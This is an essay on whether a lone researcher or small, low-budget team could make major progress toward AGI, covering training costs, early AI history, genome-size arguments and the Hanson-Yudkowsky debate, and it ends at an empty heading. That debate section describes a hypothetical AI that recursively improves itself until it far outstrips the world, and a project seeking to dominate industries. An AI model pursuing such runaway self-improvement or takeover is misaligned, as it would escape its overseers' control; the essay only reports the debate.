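# Could a small team or one person make major progress toward AGI without a large budget?

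## The claim, its different versions and its history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers disagree about how close today's systems are. Since the field began in the 1950s, some of its leading figures have thought that AGI depends on a few undiscovered fundamental ideas, and that one gifted person or a handful of people might find them without spending much. Others think that ideas about intelligence are easy to come up with, but that only tests using large amounts of computing power show which of them work. The disagreement affects who could build AGI and whether anyone else would know in advance.

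### Compute and the price of a training run

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained mainly to predict text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic controlled by billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, the computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Researchers call the computing power used "compute" and measure the total in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

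The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a language model is roughly six times its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) times the number of word fragments in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion word fragments, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Frontier labs, the few organisations that train the most capable models, have gone far past that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest training runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A good AI chip of that period sustained perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. At that rate, the run would take one chip about 40,000 years, or 100,000 chips about five months. Renting the chips at two dollars per hour each would cost about $700 million.

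Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated training costs from the cost of hardware and energy. They put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $40 million and found that the cost of the largest runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that growth held, the largest runs of 2026 cost between half a billion and a billion dollars. The companies don't publish the true figures, so outsiders can't be much more precise than "several hundred million dollars, possibly over a billion". Failed runs and the experiments before the main run cost extra.

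A million dollars spent on the same chips would buy about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twice what GPT-3 took and about one seven-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure. So nobody seriously proposes that an individual could repeat a frontier training run. People disagree about whether an individual would need to do so to make major progress toward AGI.

### Four claims, and two ways of being small

"A small team could crack AGI" can mean at least four things. The weakest version is that a small team could contribute one of the many ideas AGI turns out to need, with other people supplying the rest. A stronger version is that the team could find the decisive idea, leaving only engineering to be done. A still stronger version is that the team could build the first AGI itself. Some people also mean that it could then stay ahead, even after the rest of the world learned that AGI was possible.

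Each version of the claim needs different evidence. The history of past methods is enough to test whether small groups contribute needed ideas. The claim about a decisive idea also requires that such an idea exist, which depends on the nature of intelligence and has little to do with budgets. To build the first AGI, a small group would need its finished method to run on hardware it can afford. To stay ahead, it would need either secrecy or a lead too long for rivals with hundreds of times the compute to close.

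The stronger claims also don't always imply the weaker ones. A group might build the first AGI from other people's published ideas and models without discovering anything decisive. Or it might make the decisive discovery and publish it, only for a frontier lab to build the system first. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from proving one claim and then assuming another. A student who invents a widely used training method is good evidence that small groups contribute, but almost no evidence that a student could build AGI.

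"Small" is ambiguous too. It can refer to the number of people or to the amount of money, and even early in the field's history a project could be small in one sense but not the other. Through the 1970s most AI projects were small proof-of-concept studies, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy, the American mathematician who gave the field its name, told the historian William Aspray in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989) that the first projects at IBM and other laboratories had two or three people and no computer of their own. McCarthy's group at Stanford, which he started in 1962, also began with little more than students, but he soon found its first computer too small. He estimated that the computer he eventually got cost about as much as thirty years of one person's work, and he admitted that he had made the project big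 partly so that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would buy him a big machine. The facility that ARPA paid for in 1965 cost a million dollars, according to the biographical account *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*.

McCarthy's lab had few people but, by the standards of a university department, a lot of money. The research companies that now raise billions with a few dozen people are a much more extreme case of the same combination. A team of twenty that rents a hundred thousand chips is small, but it isn't evidence that AGI can be built on a small budget.

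### From Turing to Carmack

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first serious estimate of the labour involved. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to judge machines by whether they could pass for human in a typed conversation, and he asked how long it would take to write a program that did. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of program and stored knowledge would be enough. He himself wrote about a thousand digits a day. Sixty people working steadily for fifty years could therefore finish the job, provided they threw nothing away. (The sum works only if they also take no weekends.)

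That makes 3,000 person-years. At a present-day cost of $200,000 per programmer per year, it would come to $600 million, about the price of one frontier training run. Turing thought that much work was absurd and looked for a quicker way. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He assumed the education would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

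Almost everyone who has since argued that one person could do it has relied on some form of this idea. Turing was roughly right about the mechanism: a competent programmer can write a working version of the code that defines a modern LLM in a few hundred lines. He was wrong about the education. LLMs train on trillions of words, far more than any child reads, and that training costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

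Five years later McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer's work at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, reproduced in Living Internet's *Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference*, was for "a 2 month, 10 man study" of how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They requested $13,500 (about $160,000 today), nearly all of it for salaries, travel and rent, and none for computing. The foundation gave them $7,500.

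The four men wrote that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems, which is the mildest of the four claims, though later writers have often mocked the proposal as a promise to solve AI over a summer. The four believed that ideas were the bottleneck. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* includes a passage in which McCarthy held at the time that computers might be too slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

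The summer produced little. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, records McCarthy's verdict that the participants had not accomplished much. It also records the view of two later commentators that the real achievement was to bring together four researchers who went on to found a discipline. McCarthy did learn one concrete idea from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, list processing, which is a way of organising data inside a program. He built on it a couple of years later when he designed LISP, for decades the standard programming language of AI research.

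Expectations were high for some years afterwards. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, according to a review of early forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016). McCarthy told ARPA in 1963 that a thinking machine would take about a decade.

By the late 1970s McCarthy had become more careful, and his most quoted remark in this debate dates from then. The best source for it is *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, a December 2009 New York Times essay by John Markoff, who covered technology for the paper. Markoff reports that McCarthy wrote in 1978 that human-level AI "might require 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", but does not name the document. BBVA OpenMind gives the same date and numbers in different words, probably by way of a Spanish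 translation, and turns the last item into "the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects". Looser versions with other numbers also circulate. The remark does not appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (1978), an encyclopedia article that McCarthy drafted in the spring of that year, but the idea behind it does. He judged human-level intelligence far off until someone made a breakthrough in giving programs a general view of the world. He added that a newcomer had less to learn before reaching the frontier of AI than in physics or mathematics, which is still one of the better reasons to think an outsider might have a chance.

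People usually quote the line for the Einsteins, but McCarthy also asked for three-tenths of a Manhattan Project. That project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion during the Second World War. Three-tenths of that is roughly $11 billion in today's money, or more than ten frontier training runs. McCarthy was joking, and the decimals are part of the joke, but even so the line does not describe one person working cheaply.

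McCarthy sometimes came closer to that picture. At a conference in Texas in 1984, he told the science writer George Johnson that AI might be a problem that brilliance could solve, so that "all we lack is one Einstein". But he thought it more likely, Johnson (1984) reports in *Machinery of the Mind*, that AI resembled genetics, where about a century separated Mendel's work on peas from the discovery of DNA's structure. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) put human-level AI at perhaps five years away and perhaps five hundred. He said that it would require fundamental new ideas, and that neither computers a thousand times faster nor bigger neural networks would achieve it. His own research programme, which aimed to express common sense in mathematical logic, needed someone "young, smart, knowledgeable, and independent of the fashions in AI". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007)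 went further, writing that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

McCarthy's forecasts have not held up well. In the same 2007 article he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous, and blamed it on a missing insight into how people divide a position into parts. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players without any such insight from its designers, using large neural networks, search and a great deal of computing. He also observed that programs understood too little language to learn much by reading. LLMs have since acquired most of their information from text, on hardware that improved by much more than his factor of a thousand. Both achievements used new ideas, so he was right that ideas mattered, but he was wrong about which ones and about how much computing power they would need. Slow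 computers had already been a problem in his own laboratory, where, according to *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, they severely limited what a robot vehicle meant to steer by camera could do.

The best-known recent person to try this is John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake. In November 2019, aged 49, Carmack announced on Facebook that he would step back from his post as chief technology officer of Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality company, to work on AGI. He planned to work from home as a "Victorian Gentleman Scientist", with his son's help. His main reason was a belief that the program for general intelligence will turn out to be short. He thought he had a non-negligible chance of making a difference, and that the possible benefit was large enough to justify trying. He was claiming that he might contribute, perhaps by finding something decisive. He did not say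 that he would build the first AGI at home, and he later founded a company and took investors' money.

### Large programmes that lacked the right ideas

Some earlier programmes fell short of their goals despite large budgets, which suggests that money is not enough. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year plan for machines that would reason with stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate between languages. Its engineers based the hardware and software on formal logic, and split the work of drawing inferences among many processors. The ministry spent about $400 million. By 1992 the project had working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary workstations had become fast in the meantime. The project had not produced a machine that could converse and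 translate as planned, and the ministry gave its software away.

The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, spent about a billion dollars over ten years. Its planners promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an automated assistant for fighter pilots and the navy a battle-management system. The vehicle learned to follow roads at low speed but had trouble when light and shadow changed. By the end of the 1980s DARPA's managers had lost faith in machine intelligence as a goal and moved much of the money into fast computers. The programme's useful results included better speech recognition and a planning tool that the US military used to schedule transport in the 1991 Gulf War.

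Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and continued it at his own company until his death in 2023. He thought that programs failed because they lacked common sense, and that the solution was to write it down, one logical statement at a time, until the system had enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 350 person-years. By the end, the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced tens of millions of statements, but the system never became able to teach itself. In 2007 McCarthy, who shared Lenat's faith in logic, called Cyc a "large but spotty" collection of facts.

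Cyc is the closest anyone has come to attempting the project Turing wanted to avoid, which he estimated would take sixty people fifty years. It has taken two thousand person-years over four decades, or about fifty people working for forty years. It seems unlikely that the further thousand person-years in Turing's estimate would have made the difference.

The three failures are decent evidence that money cannot make up for a wrong approach, but they are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. Much of the Strategic Computing work, like nearly all of the other two, relied on logic and hand-written rules, so in large part the same approach failed several times. It was also McCarthy's approach, so the programmes already had a brilliant founder's ideas and were in good measure carrying them out. Nor do the failures show that a better idea would have been cheap. Markoff recounts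 that in 2005 a Stanford team won a desert race for driverless vehicles with a Volkswagen that covered 131 miles of mountain roads at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. A university team had done what a national programme could not, but it had a cluster of powerful computers in the car and nearly twenty more years of research to draw on.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

By contrast, a few people developed the main ideas behind neural networks early, but for decades those ideas did not work well enough to persuade most of the field.

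In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book analyzing mathematically what such machines could not do, and funding and interest dwindled. The inventor Ray Kurzweil points out in his book review *Thinking machines and Heart of the machine* that their proof covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without replying. In his last years Minsky, who was Kurzweil's mentor for over fifty years, came to regret the book's success.

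Kurzweil treats later events as a vindication of Rosenblatt, which is a little generous, because Rosenblatt had no good way to train a network with several layers. Backpropagation later provided one. It uses the error at the output to work out how much each connection in the earlier layers contributed to that error, and so which way to adjust the connection. Several people found versions of it from 1970 onwards, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. Backpropagation has as good a claim as any discovery in AI to be called decisive, and it came from small groups with ordinary academic means.

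But nothing very dramatic followed for a quarter of a century. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits. It had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then applied better methods from the intervening 33 years to the same small set of images and cut the errors by about 60 per cent. That was a real gain from ideas alone, but far less than it would take to turn a digit reader into a system that can hold a conversation. Most of the field accepted neural networks only after 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on graphics chips with over a million labelled photographs, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 1989 no neural-network researcher could have bought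 either the chips, which the video-game industry paid to develop, or the photographs, which the public later put on the internet.

The delay supports both sides, but on different claims. It shows that people with little money found ideas that AGI research still uses every day, long before those ideas produced major results. It also shows that having the idea was not enough to build the system. If someone had given LeCun the complete design of GPT-3 in 1989, along with all the text to train it on, the training run would have taken billions of years on his workstation, which managed a million or two arithmetic operations per second.

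McCarthy would have replied that GPT-3 is a wasteful design and that a better one would have fitted on the machines of the time, and Carmack might say the same. The history of neural networks cannot settle this, because nobody has yet found such a design.

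## The argument that general intelligence is a short program

Carmack's case for the lone researcher starts from how little information it takes to specify a brain. He made it most fully in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in early 2023. A person's entire DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, he said, and the "tiny slice" for the brain is about 40 megabytes. He reasons that since people are intelligent, a description of that size must be enough to produce intelligence. He expects the source code for AGI to run to a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. In *John Carmack*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope.

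These premises differ a lot in strength. A short description of something intelligent almost certainly exists. It is less clear that a computer program could be equally short, because DNA works inside a living cell. The number of missing insights is a guess. None of the premises concerns the cost of finding the program, which matters most to someone without a budget.

### From base pairs to lines of code

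The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6.2 billion bits or 775 megabytes. That is roughly what an old compact disc held, as *Lost in translation* observes. (Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little.)

The 40-megabyte figure is much less certain. Nobody has measured the brain's share of the genome, and it isn't obvious how to, since many genes that matter in the brain also have other functions. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, which leaves perhaps 80 megabytes for the whole body. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum put the effective information content of the entire genome at about 10 megabytes, according to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, and the brain's share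 can't be more than that. Carmack's figure is possible, but it could easily be several times too high.

To compare DNA with software, suppose that a line of code averages 40 characters, at one byte each. Carmack puts the Chrome web browser at 20 to 30 million lines.

| | Size | Equivalent lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Carmack's AGI program | about 1 MB | 30,000 |
| Effective content of the whole genome (Baum) | 10 MB | 250,000 |
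| Brain's share of the genome (Carmack) | 40 MB | 1 million |
| Whole human genome | 775 MB | 19 million |
| Chrome | about 1,000 MB | 25 million |

By this estimate, specifying a web browser takes more text than specifying a human being. Typing out Chrome at 200 characters a minute, without pausing to think, would take about forty years of full-time work, so Carmack is right that nobody could write it alone. A program of thirty thousand lines would take about a hundred hours to type, and a good programmer might write and debug it in a year or two.

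The table also shows a gap in the argument. Forty megabytes of DNA corresponds to a million lines of code, which is about thirty times more than Carmack expects to need and would take a company to write. Kurzweil also got a million lines in a similar calculation about simulating a brain in 2010, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed with him, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. Carmack explains the difference only by saying that DNA is "not tightly coded". That is plausible, since much of the brain's share of the DNA must go to keeping neurons fed and alive, but he offers no calculation. He has better evidence from existing AI programs, since the core code of GPT-3, or of DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, is only thousands of lines long.

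### The cortex as an existence proof

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a more specific version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. Each unit has around six layers of neurons, whose connections start out random and are then shaped by experience. People have invented farming, science and rockets with essentially one brain design, though life on the African savannah can hardly have prepared them for any of these. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that LLMs lack it, and that nobody has yet worked out what it is. Even if his account of the cortex is wrong, the design of the whole brain still has to fit in the genome.

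The human genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so specifying the target of a single connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) multiplies this by 10¹⁴ connections and gets 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. A worm with 302 neurons can inherit its wiring connection by connection, but human DNA must contain rules for wiring instead. A rule can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size.

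In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether short rules could specify a network with useful skills, rather than just a grid. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate the first network's connections from labels attached to its neurons. The generated network read 94 per cent of digits correctly before any further training, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing and about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. With thousandfold compression, the score was still 79 per cent. Reading digits is far simpler than general intelligence, and the brain would need 600,000-fold compression, but the experiment makes it easier to believe that a small genome can specify a capable brain.

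Zador was one of the researchers on that project. He agrees with Byrnes about the genome's size but disagrees about its contents. He thinks that nature's "secret sauce" is mostly innate structure, and that there may be no marvellous learning algorithm left to discover. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes the genome as a compressed record of what a creature's ancestors experienced. If most of the 40 megabytes is such a record, containing thousands of separate facts about faces, snakes and speech, then it is still short, but six good ideas would not be enough to reconstruct it.

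Zador's evidence is strongest for animals that must fend for themselves soon after birth. He calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning, and it is hard to see how natural selection could have given them an instinct for algebra. He also allows that the cortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit, since the areas for sight and hearing are wired in much the same way. So he and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much innate help the cortex needs before it can learn anything. The digit-reading experiment bears on this a little. Zador had hoped that compressing a network into a small genome would make it learn faster. On a harder set of photographs, the compressed networks started with higher scores but improved no faster than others, although they adapted somewhat better to one new task.

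### What the genome leaves out

When Kurzweil made his version of the argument, the biologist PZ Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that DNA is only a seed. Development adds information at every step, he argued, so measuring the seed puts no limit on the complexity of the result. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't tell you how much information it takes to make Microsoft Word, and a perfect copy of the processor doesn't come with any games.

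Myers is right that DNA isn't the only source of information. How much this hurts Carmack depends on what the other sources are.

One is the cell. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads DNA, and physics folds the resulting proteins into shape without any instructions from the genome. A programmer who wanted to run the genome on a computer would have to describe all of that first, and nobody knows how long the description would be. But AGI doesn't need cells. It needs whatever the cells compute, and the program for that might be far shorter than the recipe for growing the tissue, much as a program for adding numbers is shorter than instructions for building an adding machine out of brass. The size of the genome is therefore not a strict limit in either direction, only a hint about scale. (Software has its own fertilised egg. Researchers write short programs on top of free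 libraries such as PyTorch, which handles the mathematics of neural networks and has more than a million lines that other people wrote. Carmack says as much.)

Chance is another source. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) stresses that random variation during development and differences in environment make it impossible to predict a brain's structure from its genome. Myers adds that every neuron is unique and that the differences matter. They may well matter, but the particular random ones can't be essential, because identical twins have differently wired brains and can both do arithmetic. If intelligence needs randomness itself, a program can generate it with one line of code.

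Experience is a much more serious omission. Modern humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years with almost the same genome as ours, but for nearly all of that time they wrote nothing down and built no machines. They lacked culture, and Myers's comparison with Microsoft Word works well here. The genome specifies a newborn, who must spend about twenty years learning what other people know before being able to do the full range of adult intellectual work.

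Carmack accepts this. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that all the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive that anyone could steal, but that the thief would still have to build the right data centre and supply a "life experience curriculum". His own goal is the equivalent of a toddler, which a large team of engineers and developmental psychologists could then educate. As with Turing's child machine, educating the program would cost more than writing it.

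Byrnes replies that humans created culture without outside help. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a new sign language, whereas an LLM trained on text with no grammar would never invent one. This is good evidence that brains do more than absorb what others already know. But the children worked together, and the rest of human culture took roughly a hundred billion people over thousands of generations. An AGI could skip most of that work by reading the results. It would then need to learn well from text, which LLMs already do at great expense.

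### Whether deep learning has already found it

Today's LLMs fit Carmack's description of AGI surprisingly well. If GPT-3's core code is 5,000 lines long, it takes up about 200 kilobytes. The trained network's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The network is therefore more than a million times larger than the program that produced it, a ratio close to that between a brain's wiring and its genome. Carmack calls both the brain and these systems "a simple program exploited at massive scale". In 1990, someone could have correctly predicted from the genome that the code for a machine that converses would be short, but not how to write it or what it would cost to train.

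Byrnes's argument holds up against this comparison only if the cortex does something that AI researchers haven't already found, and readers who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about whether it does. One quoted Beren Millidge, a researcher in both neuroscience and machine learning, who wrote that "ML models have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader noted that several newer network designs match the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, without clearly beating it. This suggests that design matters less than scale, though someone else pointed out that all of these designs could share the same weakness. Another reader, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same job of building a predictive model of the world. On this view, the missing parts correspond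 to older regions of the brain, and AGI will look like an LLM with some additions.

However, brains can't run backpropagation in the form that computers use, as even the reader who quoted Millidge conceded. Carmack points out that the brain feeds its own output back into itself and learns throughout life, while a standard LLM stops changing when its training ends. Zador notes that some algorithms, when trained on raw images, develop features like those in the brain's visual system. This is weaker evidence of a shared method than it sounds, because the visual world is full of edges and any competent learner will probably learn to detect them.

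The most telling difference is the amount of data. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words before the teenage years, while a leading LLM trains on more than ten trillion, a hundred thousand times as many. Byrnes would say that the child has a better algorithm, and Zador would say that the child's ancestors did much of the learning in advance. Children also see, touch and move, which may help them learn more from each word. These explanations could all be partly true, but they have very different consequences for a small team. One person could find a better algorithm. But if the child's advantage is inherited knowledge, a machine has to get that knowledge another way, and the only method known to work so far is training on enormous amounts of data.

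Studying the cortex can't settle the matter yet. Byrnes writes that there are dozens of theories of what its layers do, and that the simulations based on them have no practical uses. But LLMs have gone far beyond four-year-olds in language and reasoning, with no inborn grammar and a structure that draws little on brain anatomy. This counts against Zador's view in 2019, when he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in either, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Understanding the cortex might still give someone a great advantage, but it no longer looks like the only way to make progress.

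### Why a short program can be hard to find

Baum, who thought of the mind as a compact program, also saw the main difficulty with the idea, which is that even a short program can be very hard to find. He estimated very roughly that 10³⁵ creatures lived during the evolution that led to humans. If each creature had been one attempt at the program, and the attempts had gone through every possible string of bits in order of length, they would have covered only the programs up to about 115 bits long, the length of about fourteen characters of text.

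Evolution did far better than that because it kept what worked and altered it a little at a time. Baum imagined a method that could find the best n-bit program in only n⁴ attempts. For his own estimate of 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10³¹ attempts, which is within evolution's reach. A program of Carmack's length, about 10 million bits, would take 10²⁸. The formula is only an illustration, and Palermo doubts that evolution resembles a search for a single best program. Still, it shows how a program could be short enough to email yet far beyond what anyone could find by trial and error.

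The physicist Steve Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, complained that most analyses cover what it would take to simulate a brain but omit what it would take to evolve one. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports an estimate of the latter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman. They estimated that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to match the computation involved in the whole evolution of intelligence. Even this might be too optimistic, because only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make the estimate.

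On the other hand, researchers don't have to repeat evolution. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and most of its trials involved other traits, such as immune systems and digestion. Researchers can work out why a change helped, and they can borrow ideas from one another. People designed aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of flight. Researchers must need far fewer than 10²⁸ attempts, but we can't tell from the genome whether they need a thousand, which one person might manage, or a hundred million.

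Byrnes agrees that simple ideas can be hard to find. His argument depends on this, because otherwise somebody would presumably have found the core of intelligence by now. He mentions wheels on suitcases, which came surprisingly late, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unresolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show how a simple core could have gone unnoticed, but they also suggest that the next person to look is less likely to find it cheaply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, yet discovering it had taken many years of research.

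Carmack's estimate of half a dozen insights comes from his reading, not from the DNA argument. He told Dallas Innovates that he asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, what he needed to know, and Sutskever gave him a list of about 40 papers that he said contained 90 per cent of what mattered. Carmack read them all and found a handful of fairly simple ideas, with no "black-magic mathematical wizardries", and he expects the remaining ideas to be similar. They may well be, but those 40 papers were selected from many thousands, and it was far from obvious at the time which ones would matter.

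Evidence from the brain is mixed on how many separate innovations intelligence needs. According to Zador, the basic organisation of the cortex is about 100 million years old, and there is no sign that human brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain doesn't. So the final step to human intelligence may have been small. But evolution works by small improvements, each of which has to be useful by itself, and one of Byrnes's readers inferred from this that the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. The genome has ample room for that many, though one of them may provide most of the benefit.

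One person could very probably write the core code of an AGI if someone else supplied the design. LLMs are better evidence for this than DNA is. But the size of the genome is almost no evidence about whether one person could find the design. Hsu thought the best hope was to cheat by copying the brain, which already has a working design. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out that design. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that his own research "might pan out, it probably won't."

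## Whether one discovery would be enough

The code for a general intelligence might be short and still combine hundreds of separate discoveries. If so, finding the central idea would leave most of the work undone, and a large industry would probably finish it before a small team could. The best-known argument about this is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI and its dangers since the 1990s, and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated on a blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their posts and a transcript of the live debate.

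Yudkowsky expected a single project to build an AI good enough at programming to improve its own design. The improved version would make further improvements, and within weeks or even hours it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. He called this process "foom", and the debaters referred to the project as "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson expected AI to advance as most technologies do, through many small contributions from many firms, with nobody staying very far ahead for long.

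### Engelbart and the chimpanzees

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements to itself and eventually take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand astonished computer professionals. But in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

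Hanson thinks that even travelling forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 2011 he compared this to programming languages, which improve faster when more people use them. On this view, a machine alone in a basement would miss everyone else's improvements and would need some other huge advantage to make up for it.

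Engelbart's tools made his programmers somewhat faster, but Yudkowsky thought a better AI would itself be a better programmer, so each improvement would directly help produce the next. This is a substantive reply to Hanson, because the team would not have to find the thousands of small insights itself if its machine could find them.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a precedent. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but can't do science, and he inferred that a few changes in design carried our ancestors over a threshold. He compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90 per cent of the digits right does not get you 90 per cent of the person. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them were big. Hanson suspected that humans had pulled ahead mainly because they learned to cooperate and to pass on what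 they knew, which makes our success look more like an industry's than a lone inventor's.

Hanson conceded that one discovery could give a group a large lead if engineers were trying to copy a human brain into software. Such a copy would be useless until it was correct, and then it would work as well as a person. If the last missing piece were the software model of a brain cell, and computers were already cheap, the first group to get the model right could run a great many copies. He thought this relatively unlikely.

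They also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said that his organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson replied that firms in Silicon Valley let their secrets leak because they gain even more from other firms' leaks. A small group that keeps its own work private while reading everyone else's has an advantage only while its larger rivals keep publishing, and the frontier labs now publish much less than they did.

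### How the predictions have fared

In 2023 someone who had read the whole debate of about 700 pages scored its predictions and judged that Hanson had done slightly better. Hanson's clearest success was predicting that AI designs would converge, as cars did once there were roads and filling stations to fit. Yudkowsky had expected projects to use such different designs that one project's improvements would be of little use to another. Today nearly all leading systems are neural networks, and most are transformers, so a better way of training a text model often helps with images or speech too.

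Hanson's view of computing power also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously, which is roughly what AlexNet did a year later. Yudkowsky had thought a human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and had never suggested that progress would require data centres costing billions.

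Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, which Hanson admired, was a dead end. He has also claimed GPT-3 as support for his view, because it is fairly simple but does many different things, whereas Hanson's view suggested that engineers would have to build in each skill separately. The scorer could not find a clear prediction of this in the debate. Some readers still thought the scorer had been too lenient with Hanson, since someone who took his admiration for Cyc seriously would hardly have expected large neural networks to work at all. Another reader objected that sharing is less common than it looks, because labs usually train each new model from scratch.

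Whether AI needs a few insights or thousands matters most for a small team, but it is also the hardest question to judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. But most of the difference may have come from extra compute, and the transformer is a simple idea that a few people had. One reader suggested that if modern research papers could be sent back to 2008, people would have got a long way with the hardware they had. The papers would certainly have saved them years of searching. But training GPT-3 would have taken 10,000 of the best graphics chips of 2008 about three years, even if the chips had had enough memory, so the papers alone would not have let a small team build it.

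So Hanson described the AI industry better than Yudkowsky did, which makes it unlikely that one person or a small team with little money will build the first self-improving machine. It does not refute the idea of such a machine, since nobody had one during the years the scoring covers.

### Why nobody has found it already

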